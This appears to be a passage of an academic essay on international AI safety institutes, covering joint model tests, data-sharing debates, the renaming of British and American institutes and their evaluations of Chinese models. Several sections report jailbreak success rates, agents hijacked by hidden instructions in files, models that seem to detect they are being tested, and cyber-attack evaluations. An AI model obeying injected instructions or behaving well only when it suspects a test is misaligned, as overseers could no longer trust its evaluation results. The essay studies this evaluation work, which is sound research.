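On 14 July the UK government banned phone companies from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and ordered them to remove all Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. In *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027*, ministers presented the decision as a response to the sanctions and the NCSC's new advice.

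### Test results or pressure from allies?

The official explanation, that the sanctions changed the technical facts, is stronger than critics sometimes acknowledge. The NCSC had already warned in January that more sanctions could change its assessment. Its objection to untested chips and tools was also a real engineering concern, especially with a company whose existing software was so poor.

Others thought that Britain had simply given way to pressure. David Meyer (2020), in *The U.K. is finally banning Huawei's 5G equipment*, attributed the decision to pressure from Washington and from Conservative MPs, more than thirty of whom had rebelled over Huawei in March, two months before the new chip rule. A writer for the Council on Foreign Relations counted it as a win for the Trump administration. Donald Trump himself claimed the credit, according to PoliticsHome's *China condemns 'disappointing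 and wrong' UK Huawei ban*. The *Observer*, in an article reprinted by the Taipei Times (2020), reported that British officials had privately told Huawei that the reasons were partly "geopolitical" and had given it the impression that Britain might reconsider if Trump lost the next election.

The Express Tribune's *UK banned Huawei because of 'US pressure'* (2022) quotes Vince Cable, a former business secretary, as saying that Britain imposed the ban "because the Americans told us we should do it". But Cable had left the government in 2015, and the newspaper took the quotation from CGTN, a Chinese state broadcaster.

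Relations with China were also getting worse for other reasons. Telecoms Tech News (2020) linked Boris Johnson's reported plans to phase out Huawei to disputes over the coronavirus and Hong Kong.

The timing suggests that test results did not decide the matter. The government knew about the poor engineering in January and let Huawei in anyway. A parliamentary committee had reached a similar view in 2019. Its chairman, Norman Lamb, wrote that there were no technical grounds for excluding Huawei completely, though there might be geopolitical or ethical ones, according to Computer Weekly's *No technical grounds to ban Huawei, DCMS told*. Between January and July the evaluators discovered nothing that would explain the reversal. The oversight board's *Annual Report 2020* states that the board had no input into that year's policy decisions.

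The ban also went further than the technical argument required. In its revised advice, the NCSC (2020) told phone companies not to buy equipment affected by the new rule, but it was still prepared to oversee the 5G equipment they already had. This advice explains why ministers stopped new purchases much better than it explains why they ordered companies to remove the old equipment.

The two explanations overlap, because the American government used its control over chip-making tools to change what British testers could do. The NCSC expected Washington to keep adjusting the sanctions until they worked. The sanctions most likely gave ministers a sound technical reason for a decision that allies and MPs already wanted. Without the chip rule, ministers might have resisted for longer or lowered the 35 per cent limit step by step.

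*The Security of 5G* (2020), a report by the House of Commons Defence Committee, argued that possible damage to Britain's alliances was reason enough to begin removing Huawei, according to the trade magazine Professional Security. The Independent reported that the committee also believed it had "clear evidence of collusion between Huawei and the Chinese state". Testing could not have answered that charge, because it concerned what the company might do in future on Beijing's orders, and government tests of Chinese AI models have the same limit.

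The Banbury centre stayed open after the decision. On 1 November 2020 Huawei moved it into a separate company that was not on the American blacklist, which removed the legal obstacle to sending it equipment. In its *Annual Report 2021*, the board recorded that Huawei had fixed all the vulnerabilities the centre had reported during 2020 and had supplied eight product builds that evaluators could match to their source code. The NCSC still saw no overall improvement in quality. By then the results mattered much less, because British phone companies could no longer buy Huawei's 5G equipment.

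## What do governments share when they test AI together?

Huawei let British evaluators read its source code, which would have been valuable to a competitor or a hacker. The Network's joint tests have not required anything so sensitive. In the three its members have published, the institutes mostly used public test questions and models that anyone can download, and they spent much of their time finding out why their scores differed. Functional spillover depends on one task making the next one necessary, so these details matter because they show what the testers have needed from one another.

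### The pilot of 2024

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first joint test in October and November 2024, with advice from other members. They chose Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released for anyone to use, and their experts met every week. According to the Network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, they knew at least two of their three benchmarks were probably too easy for the model. They wanted to learn how to run a test together rather than find new results.

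One benchmark consisted of school maths problems. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. Singapore's first score was 89.9 per cent, Britain's was 94.8 and the American one was 96.4. The teams exchanged their code and the model's full outputs, and traced the gap to small differences in how the program picked the final answer out of the model's text and how much the model could write before the program cut it off. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2.

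Another benchmark consisted of questions about a passage of text, including some that the passage did not answer. It is scored with F1, which combines precision (P), the share of the model's answer that is right, with recall (R), the share of the right answer that the model gave: F1 = 2PR/(P + R). If the right answer has four words and the model gives those four plus four extra words, P is 0.5, R is 1 and F1 is about 0.67. On a scale of 0 to 100, the United States got 82.7, Singapore 77.5 and Britain 73.3.

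This time the scores differed because the teams had prompted the model differently, not because anyone had made a mistake. The American team had asked the model to reason first and had spent longer improving its instructions, while the other two had kept theirs basic. The British reading score was nearly ten points lower than the American one, so a government that saw only the British score would have thought the model worse at reading than a government that saw only the American score.

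The Americans also tested the model in fourteen languages. It did best in English and far worse in Swahili and Yoruba, but the testers' examples of reasoning were all in English, which may have widened the gap. The members concluded that they needed native speakers.

### Ten languages

Singapore and Japan led the main part of the second test, which the Network presented in Paris in February 2025. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. The institutes took 699 prompts from three existing benchmarks, covering privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules). They tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, including English and Telugu, using only a selection of the prompts for some languages. Singapore ran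 all the tests, Japan and Australia repeated some of them, and the members translated prompts and judged answers in languages their staff spoke.

A third model graded every answer before people checked it. On average, the human graders found 85.1 per cent of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7 per cent of the other's. The institutes did not reveal which model was which. Safeguards were usually a little weaker in languages other than English, and weakest against jailbreaking.

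The grading model's ratings differed from those of human graders on about 18.9 per cent of the Japanese answers and 15 per cent of the Telugu ones. It often misjudged answers that began with a warning. In one case, a user asked whether a lock of hair they had from a named man would work for a DNA test. The tested model explained what kind of hair was needed and how to store it, then recommended getting legal advice. The grading model rated this answer acceptable, but the human graders thought it helped the user violate the man's privacy.

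Some problems came from the tests rather than the models. The Canadian institute judged the Cantonese answers by the laws that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help infringe the copyright on T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright expired in Canada in 2016, so there was no infringement for the model to refuse.

Britain led a separate set of cybersecurity tests. The Network's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) describes how the British institute tested Mistral Large on Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking puzzles, and on 13,000 prompts from an internal French benchmark, running everything ten times. The members had agreed beforehand to use the same British software, Inspect, so they avoided much of the work of reconciling results, which had slowed the pilot.

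This is functional spillover on a very small scale. The institutes shared code because their scores did not match, then adopted common software because the code was hard to compare. But both steps stayed within testing. The French benchmark was a more unusual contribution because it was one government's internal material, while most of the rest was already public.

### Agents that leak and steal

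The third test covered AI agents. The Network published its first results on 17 July 2025, when the members met in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account. Every member except the United States took part in the test.

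Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of private information, which gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages. In some tasks the user openly asked for something harmful. In others the request was harmless, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden malicious instruction. The remaining tasks were harmless but easy to handle badly, such as sending information to a person who shares a name with someone else. All the tools were simulated, so no agent could send a real email or move real money.

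The larger model passed 46 per cent of the tasks on average and the smaller one 23 per cent. Refusing a harmless request counted as a failure, and so did being unable to finish a harmless task. In English, agents were unable to complete about 30 per cent of the harmless tasks. A low score could therefore mean that an agent was dangerous or that it was not very capable.

Grading was also harder than in the earlier test. Two AI graders disagreed with people on 15 to 41 per cent of tasks, depending on the grader and the language, and were usually more lenient. France tried a different prompt for the graders. South Korea varied the agents' settings and found that larger models generally behaved more safely, with one exception it could not explain.

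For the cybersecurity part, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open models on Cybench and on an easier set of 79 puzzles, changing one setting at a time. Most changes made little difference. One model reached its limit of 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) in about 81 per cent of its failed attempts at Cybench, but doubling the limit hardly helped. The American institute did not take part, but the testers used a version of Cybench that it had written and posted online.

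Members did different kinds of work. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) records each institute's role in the three exercises and finds that the leaders always ran the models themselves. It found no record of Canada or Kenya running a model. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the agent test, but Singapore ran them. The published reports do not explain whether Canada and Kenya preferred this arrangement or lacked an alternative. Either way, a member can contribute a good deal without handling a model, so the Network can involve a government without trusting it with one.

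### What the members wrote down

Adan and colleagues found no further joint test by October 2026. Singapore and South Korea have separately tested whether agents leak data during routine work, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). The Network as a whole turned to written guidance.

In February 2026, the members published points of agreement that reflect what had gone wrong in the tests. According to the AI Security Institute's summary, evaluators should report how uncertain their results are, check transcripts for errors, and state the main findings in terms that non-specialists can follow. The members did not settle whether every test should begin with a theory of how an ability could cause harm, or how to test whole AI systems as opposed to the models inside them.

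The Network's July 2026 guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, includes a rule for dividing up test questions. With 100 questions, an evaluator might use three for first experiments, 75 for improving the prompts and settings, and 22 for the final score. Nobody should look at those 22 beforehand, because the score would then partly measure how well the evaluator prepared the model for those particular questions. The members call this one of the most common and serious mistakes.

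Evaluators should also keep complete logs from the model and any AI grader, and record the model version, code version and all settings. In the pilot, the three teams could explain their maths scores only because they had kept the outputs. Settings matter because they affect models differently. The larger token allowance made almost no difference in the joint test of 2025, but British research that the members cite found that larger allowances raised success rates in cyber tests.

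Another rule is to report any sign that a model has detected that it is being tested. The members add that a model may detect this without mentioning it, and that nobody yet has a good way to measure this.

The guidance does not cover how to interpret results, so ten governments could follow it exactly, get the same score and still disagree about whether the model was too dangerous to sell. The guidance also draws heavily on an earlier American document, NIST AI 800-2, so the United States has had more influence on the methods than its absence from the last joint test suggests.

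### From open methods to unreleased models

*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes a way for the British and American institutes to decide what to share with the other members of the Network. An institute would check whether information that seems useful to share contains a company's secrets, and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or endanger national security. If neither is true, the institute would share it. If either is true, it would withhold the information from the Network for the time being, though it may still tell a trusted ally. Unclear cases would depend on national priorities.

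The table ranks five kinds of information from least to most sensitive. The second column applies her proposal, and the third covers only the published joint work.

| What governments could share | Thurnherr's advice | What the Network has done |
|---|---|---|
| Methods and definitions | Share by default | Published guidance and lists of agreed points |
| Testing software | Share by default | Used Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, both open to anyone |
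| Overall scores | Decide case by case once the model is on sale | Published scores, often without saying which model earned them |
| Detailed findings on cyber or biological abilities | Decide case by case, or withhold if a leak would be dangerous | Compared transcripts from cyber tests; published no joint biological test |
| Unreleased models and their results | Withhold from the Network, perhaps share with an ally | Nothing |

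The order is only approximate. A transcript of a model solving a public hacking puzzle is probably less sensitive than a single number showing that an unreleased model can help design a pathogen. Timing also matters, because a test result that could damage a company before a launch is easier to share afterwards.

The institutes have a practical reason to be careful about what they share, because most of them depend on developers' goodwill, and a company whose secrets reach nine other governments may stop cooperating. Developers have drawn up similar rules. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, which reflects discussions among the forum's member AI companies, divides biological test information into what anyone may see, what only trusted experts may see, and what should stay private.

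Thurnherr also warns that sharing too much could lead to a research "monoculture", in which everyone uses the same methods and so makes the same mistakes. The pilot partly supports this worry. Singapore's scoring problem came to light because three teams had written their own code and got different answers. If all three had used the same faulty program, they would have agreed on the wrong number. Common software makes results easier to compare, but it removes some of the disagreements that expose errors.

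### What rivals could safely work on

Thurnherr was writing about sharing among friendly governments. She also contributed to Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, which examines the harder question of what governments could share with an adversary. The paper considers four risks. Joint work might advance dangerous AI capabilities everywhere, or help the rival more than one's own country. It might reveal other national secrets, such as weaknesses in the power grid. It might also give the rival a chance to commit sabotage, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

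Bucknall and colleagues apply these tests to four kinds of work. They judge that rivals can more easily cooperate on writing common protocols, such as a definition of an AI incident, and on research into verification, or how to check claims about a model or a data centre. Protocols mostly record what both sides already know. Verification can be limited to confirming a specific claim, much as the Open Skies Treaty let countries photograph one another's territory only with sensors of an agreed resolution. Shared infrastructure is harder. Joint evaluations are also harder, partly because tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear abilities involve security secrets.

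The case for verification seems weaker than the case for protocols. The paper points out that inspectors in a data centre could learn about its hardware and security systems, and that a rival helping to design a verification tool could build in a way to cheat. Publishing the design and paying outsiders to find flaws would reduce the second risk, but not the first. The paper ranks kinds of cooperation by risk and does not try to measure their benefits, so the ranking doesn't show where joint work would do the most good.

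By these criteria, the Network could share most of what it has produced with a rival. Its guidance is a protocol in the paper's sense, and according to the paper, general testing software such as Inspect probably does not expose national secrets. The sensitivity of the work so far therefore cannot explain why membership is limited to friendly governments. The limit might have made sense if members had planned from the start to move on to more dangerous material.

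### Where the testers would need secrecy

Tests of dangerous abilities are different because they require sensitive information. To find out whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent, an evaluator needs questions about nerve agents and someone who can check the answers. Many of these experts work in defence laboratories and cannot discuss the subject with anyone who lacks a security clearance. The questions and answers have to stay on protected computers because together they amount to instructions for making the weapon.

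Because of these needs, a testing institute turns first to its own country's security agencies, and only later, if at all, to foreign ones. The American government found its experts at home, in the TRAINS taskforce, which did not need a foreign partner to begin its work. According to ANSI's *US Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024), the taskforce covers nuclear, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities.

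Pressure for an international arrangement starts when one institute wants to check another's findings. The Canadian institute addressed this in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which Canada's industry ministry (ISED) published in July 2026 as part of a series by Network members. The paper recommends that evaluators describe dangerous datasets publicly but release the contents only in limited cases, after careful vetting, to people with a legitimate need for them. It also suggests that evaluators could securely send details of successful jailbreaks to Network members.

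That proposal goes further than anything in the published joint tests. Members would need a secure channel for sending the details, and vetting would require ten governments to accept one another's judgement about whom to trust. The Network's four Five Eyes members would need few new rules. Kenya, Singapore, Japan and South Korea might need new agreements, unless the other members left them out. A shared need for secrecy could therefore divide the Network as easily as bring it closer together.

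The Canadian paper suggests that institutes avoid the problem by describing how a dataset was made and supplying a few harmless, artificial examples. A partner could use these to judge whether a test was sensible without seeing anything dangerous. But it could not rerun the test, so it would have to trust the score.

Such trust is harder to justify if models can tell when someone is testing them. In the agent test, Seah and colleagues counted at least seven English cases in which an agent seemed to know that its environment was simulated. One agent was asked to invent a person and apply for an American social security number. It did so, but called the task an exercise and advised using such simulations responsibly. It might have refused if it had thought the application was real. A model could also behave well only because it suspects a test. A partner that sees only the score therefore cannot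 tell whether it is too high or too low.

A worried partner would probably ask for the transcripts next. If the model never mentioned its suspicions in them, the partner might want to examine the model's internal workings, which can reveal more but also makes the model easier to steal or tamper with. Doubts about a fairly harmless number could thus lead governments to ask for the most closely guarded information in the table, a real case of one task making the next necessary. So far, the institutes have chosen a less demanding remedy. After the agent test, they recommended making the simulated tools behave more like real ones, which requires better programming but no secrets.

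## Have the AI testing institutes become security agencies?

While the Network's testers worked on making simulated tools more realistic, several of their governments gave the institutes more security work at home, with Britain and the United States going furthest. This is weak evidence for any theory of spillover, because a government can bring its testing institute closer to its own defence ministry without telling other governments anything. Security work at home can lead to security cooperation abroad, but it can also continue for years without leading to any.

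### Britain changes one word

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute was being renamed the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* lists the institute's new partners. It would assess the risks of frontier models with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence, and draw on the expertise of the NCSC, which had overseen the testing of Huawei. A new team would work with the Home Office on criminal misuse, such as making child sexual abuse images. The institute would not deal with bias or freedom of speech.

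Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. They are mostly right, since the governments that discussed testing at Bletchley in 2023 already had national security in mind. But *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) points out that the institute had promised in 2023 to study bias and misinformation. The renaming therefore narrowed the institute's work and added partners in defence and policing.

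Ten days later Kyle told Parliament that the institute would test models "wherever they come from, open or closed", and that Britain would share the research with its allies to show its commitment to "our shared security" (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). This statement did connect testing with alliances, although Kyle announced no new agreement with any ally.

AI Now, a research institute critical of the AI industry, saw the defence partnership as a sign that Britain was turning to frontier AI for defence and national security. The official announcement supports a more modest claim, because it describes the partnership's purpose as assessing risks. A laboratory can help test whether a model can design a nerve agent without helping the army use the model.

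In July 2026 the prime minister broke up the technology ministry and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government. AI strategy and the use of AI in public services moved with it, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, so the aim seems to have been central control of AI policy in general. The UK government's *AI Security Institute* page still describes the institute's mission as giving governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI".

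### The American institute's six tasks

Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, announced on 3 June 2025 that the American AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) gives the center six tasks.

| Task | Key words in the official text |
|---|---|
| Write guidelines and help industry develop voluntary standards | "measure and improve the security of AI systems" |
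| Make voluntary agreements with developers and test their models | "unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that may pose risks to national security" |
| Compare American and foreign AI, and follow the adoption of foreign AI | "U.S. and adversary AI systems" |
| Look for weaknesses and foreign influence in adversaries' AI | "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior" |
| Develop and run tests with other departments | "the Department of Defense" and "the Intelligence Community", among others |
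| Represent the United States abroad | "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" |

Under the statement, CAISI also works regularly with the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, which are one of the main tools of security alignment. But CAISI does not look much like an intelligence agency, since its own evaluations are unclassified and its agreements with American developers are voluntary.

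Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025), writing for the Harvard Kennedy School, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and global competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, described the change as "[t]he continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name".

MacKenzie is right about national security testing, which began under the previous administration. The TRAINS taskforce of November 2024 included defence and intelligence agencies, the departments of Energy and Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health (US Department of Energy, 2024). Ten national laboratories also joined, according to PNNL (2024), which is one of them. NIST (2024) presented the taskforce as carrying out President Biden's National Security Memorandum on AI. Carvao's reading better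 fits the tasks concerning adversaries and foreign regulation, because those tasks made competition an explicit part of a testing institute's job.

The sixth task is aimed at friendly governments as much as rivals. Kraus notes that the Trump administration has lobbied against the EU's AI Act, and the EU's AI Office, which enforces the act, belongs to the Network along with the American institute. A government preparing a security bloc would not normally tell its representatives to resist a fellow member's laws.

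The term "Super Intelligence" in the institute's current name is less significant than it sounds. Terrill (2026) explains in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* that the whole federal government has adopted "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists almost the same six tasks, with "SI" in place of "AI".

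A change in who supervises the staff may matter more. *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (Reuters, October 2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information that three senior officials from the institute would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, the head of science and technology policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Also in October, President Trump made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, his "AI czar".

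This is roughly what one would expect from Hoffmann's argument about high politics, although the institute remains at NIST and still does ordinary technical work. NIST recently announced draft guidance on uplift studies, which is open for public comment until 22 February 2027.

### Members with a different arrangement

France tied its institute to a security body from the beginning. When the government created the National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security in early 2025, it put the institute under the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which advises the prime minister, and the economy ministry's directorate for enterprises. The institute brings together existing bodies, including the national cybersecurity agency, a computer science research institute and a measurement laboratory. Even so, a civilian institute could have done the work that France contributed to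 the Network's joint tests.

Singapore placed its institute at Nanyang Technological University's Digital Trust Centre. Canada's belongs to the industry ministry and pays for academic research as well as government work. Japan's is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a public body that supports the computer industry and cybersecurity. None of the three has become part of its country's defence ministry.

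An institute's place in government is a poor guide to its foreign ties. Canada kept a civilian institute, yet its renewed partnership with Britain sends sensitive reporting through Five Eyes channels. France has a security secretariat in charge but does not belong to the Five Eyes. If security work at home reliably led to intelligence sharing abroad, we would expect France to have the Five Eyes link rather than Canada.

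### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

CAISI, the American institute, was assigned to study "adversary" AI and soon produced results. Most of the Chinese models it has tested are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them, and CAISI did not need the developers' permission to test them.

The first evaluation, in September 2025, covered three DeepSeek models and four American ones across 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Agents built on it were 12 times as likely as those built on American models to obey malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task. CAISI also reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese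 Communist Party narratives as the American models, and that one American model matched the performance of DeepSeek's best at a 35 per cent lower cost.

| Chinese model | Results published | American models for comparison | Main finding on ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | The best American model solved over 20 per cent more software and cyber tasks |
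| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss | 40 per cent on the Cybench hacking puzzles, against 73.5 for GPT-5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | About eight months behind the American frontier |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and others | Similar overall to GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier |
| Kimi K3 (tested with Britain) | July 2026 | Leading American models | Reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on average, against 28.5 |

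CAISI must combine results from very different tests into one score to say that a model is eight months behind. It borrows a method from school examinations that places models and tasks on the same scale. In CAISI (2026), the chance that model i solves task j is p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where θᵢ is the model's ability, δⱼ is the task's difficulty, and σ is a curve that turns the difference into a probability. If ability and difficulty are equal, the chance is one half.

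CAISI then rescales the abilities so that each 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time. CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

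### Did the tests serve competition?

Critics can cite Lutnick, who said that the 2025 report made it clear that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". President Trump's AI Action Plan had ordered CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models. In NIST's list of CAISI's announcements since June 2025, every evaluation of a particular company's models covers a Chinese company and compares its models with American ones.

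The choice of measures suggests the same thing. Prices and download figures are better evidence of market share than of danger, and CAISI tested for the Chinese government's narratives without reporting a similar test for any other government's. Some of this may have an innocent explanation. A model that is easy to hijack does more harm if many companies use it, so a testing institute has reason to track downloads. American developers also usually share their unreleased models in confidence, which makes those results harder to publish.

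The sharpest dispute over method concerns DeepSeek V4 Pro. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model matches American models released about two months earlier, while CAISI put the lag at eight months. CAISI also found it nearly equal to Opus 4.6 on graduate-level science questions, with 90 per cent against 91. But it did worse on tests that DeepSeek had not reported, such as PortBench, where models translate software from one programming language to another. DeepSeek's model scored 44 per cent and Opus 4.6 scored 60. CAISI wrote PortBench and keeps it private, which prevents developers from training models on the answers but also prevents DeepSeek from checking the result.

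CAISI replies that it committed to its set of tests in advance, which answers the charge that it picked whichever tests made DeepSeek look bad. Critics can still object that an American agency decided which abilities count, and giving equal weight to five fields (cyber, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics) is itself a choice.

The 2026 evaluations look more like ordinary measurement, though. CAISI reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), testers used the Chinese developer's own mathematics prompt; without it, scores would have been 5 to 10 per cent lower. They found that no publicly available attack hijacked the model. The assessment also leaves out political narratives, which CAISI had measured in Kimi K2 Thinking the previous December. Singling out Chinese models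 serves American competitive interests, but the results seem honestly reported, and other governments could use them without accepting Lutnick's conclusions.

### Other governments test the same models

Britain's institute has made similar measurements. It studied how far open-weight models trail the frontier in hacking ability and concluded that defenders have "a short window to prepare", according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). The institute treated this lag as the time left to fix vulnerable computers, whereas Lutnick took DeepSeek's lag as proof of American success.

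Japan's civilian institute has also tested a Chinese model for hacking skills, so such testing evidently doesn't require a security agency. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, and on 17 September CAISI judged it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, so a government's findings are useful here. On 30 October the Japanese institute published its own evaluation, which put the model's ability to write attack code at more than twice its predecessor's, according to the 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

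Agencies in the European Union were evaluating Chinese open-weight models on secure infrastructure in October 2026. Ofonagoro (2026), in *EU Agencies Test Chinese Open-Weight AI Models*, stresses that organisations still need testing, access controls and oversight when they run such a model on their own computers. This is mainly a user's concern, because an agency that may want to use a model needs to know whether it is safe to install. CAISI also has to judge how well the United States is competing with China, so it and an EU agency might draw different conclusions from the same hijacking test.

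*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is the only one of these evaluations that two Network members published together. Moonshot AI had released the model on 16 July and planned to let anyone download it by 27 July. The two institutes published their results on 23 July, in time to warn defenders. Kimi K3 completed a full simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models did so in six and seven. In 41 exploit-writing tasks, it never gained full control of the target program, while the strongest models did so 20 times on average.

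The Kimi K3 test, which examined the offensive cyber ability of a rival country's new model, comes much closer to security work than anything the Network has published. But the older partnership between Britain and the United States explains the test more easily than the Network does. The two countries agreed in April 2024 to test models together, months before the Network existed. Singapore, which had led much of the Network's joint testing, did not take part in the Kimi K3 test.

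### What happened to the Network's own mission

By contrast, the Network's published work by 2026 dealt almost entirely with how to run automated evaluations, although its early plans had included safety research and incident monitoring. On the day the British and American institutes published their Kimi K3 results, UK AISI also posted its account of the Network's Seoul meeting on best practice in measurement.

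American policy probably explains part of this. Kraus links the wider retreat from safety to the Trump administration's distrust of regulation and multilateral bodies, to competition with China, and to industry lobbying. He also shows that France had begun to turn against strict rules in 2023, a year before Trump's election, so American policy cannot be the only cause. Measurement may simply have been the part of the original programme that nobody objected to, since a regulator in Brussels and an opponent of regulation in Washington can both want accurate scores.

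In February 2026 NIST promised that CAISI would use the Network's discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests" and for high-quality measurement science. CAISI has pursued influence over testing methods there, rather than trying to turn the Network into an instrument of American security policy, as the promise might suggest. The members' guidance already draws on American work. An American company gains if other governments test its models by methods it already uses at home. None of this requires the members to share intelligence or adopt a common policy towards China.

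The Network has gained neither tasks nor authority, and spillover in Schmitter's sense requires both. The case for spillback is stronger. The members had run no further joint test by October 2026, the United States had missed the last one, and incident monitoring had dropped out of the published work. NIST's recent announcements include practices for handling incidents during training and testing, but those announcements come from the American institute, not the Network.

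However, spillback also requires a loss of authority, and the Network never had any. Its members are still writing guidance and plan to cover agents next, so it has not decayed into an annual meeting either. Encapsulation is the better description, although the Network first shrank to a task narrow enough to protect. That description would no longer fit if the members began to pool their findings on models such as GLM-5.3, which the American and Japanese institutes assessed separately.

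## Are the governments that test AI together forming a security bloc?

The Network's members have not pooled their findings on Chinese models, but seven of the ten have joined Pax Silica, an American-led coalition meant to reduce their dependence on China. It covers what a country needs to build and run AI, from minerals and electricity to chips and data centres. Trade and foreign ministries seem to have built the coalition without help from the testers, though a neofunctionalist might mistake it for the security alignment that joint testing was supposed to produce.

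### Pax Silica

Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, launched Pax Silica in Washington on 12 December 2025. Representatives of Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea signed its declaration with him, according to the Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026). The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* also counts the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates as original participants, and lists Canada, the EU, Taiwan and the OECD as guests. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* (2026) says the aim is to compete with China on the supply chains that AI depends on.

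No country controls all of those supply chains. For example, only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Analysts call such a stage a chokepoint because whoever controls it can hold up everyone else. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that some observers saw Pax Silica as a "club" whose members could enforce chokepoints in the chip trade, though the State Department always said the initiative was more about AI than chips.

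In the founding text, which the Lithuanian government's *Pax Silica Declaration* reproduces, the signers say they intend to strengthen "economic and national security cooperation". They want to rely less on any one supplier and to help one another enforce their own rules protecting sensitive technology. They never name China, but they complain of overcapacity and dumping, as Western governments often do about Chinese industry. They list advanced AI models as an area for cooperation but do not mention evaluations or testing institutes.

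The Pax Silica coalition grew quickly and had 24 members by 25 June 2026, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) records that the EU joined that day. The Commission confirmed that the declaration was a political statement with no legal force, according to Tao's *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (2026), an article in China's state-run *Global Times*.

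### The San Francisco Declaration

Ten governments went further on 15 November 2026, when they signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity at a retreat Helberg had convened in San Francisco. The signers were Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to both Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), a report by the news agency ANI on the State Department's announcement, and Combs's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026).

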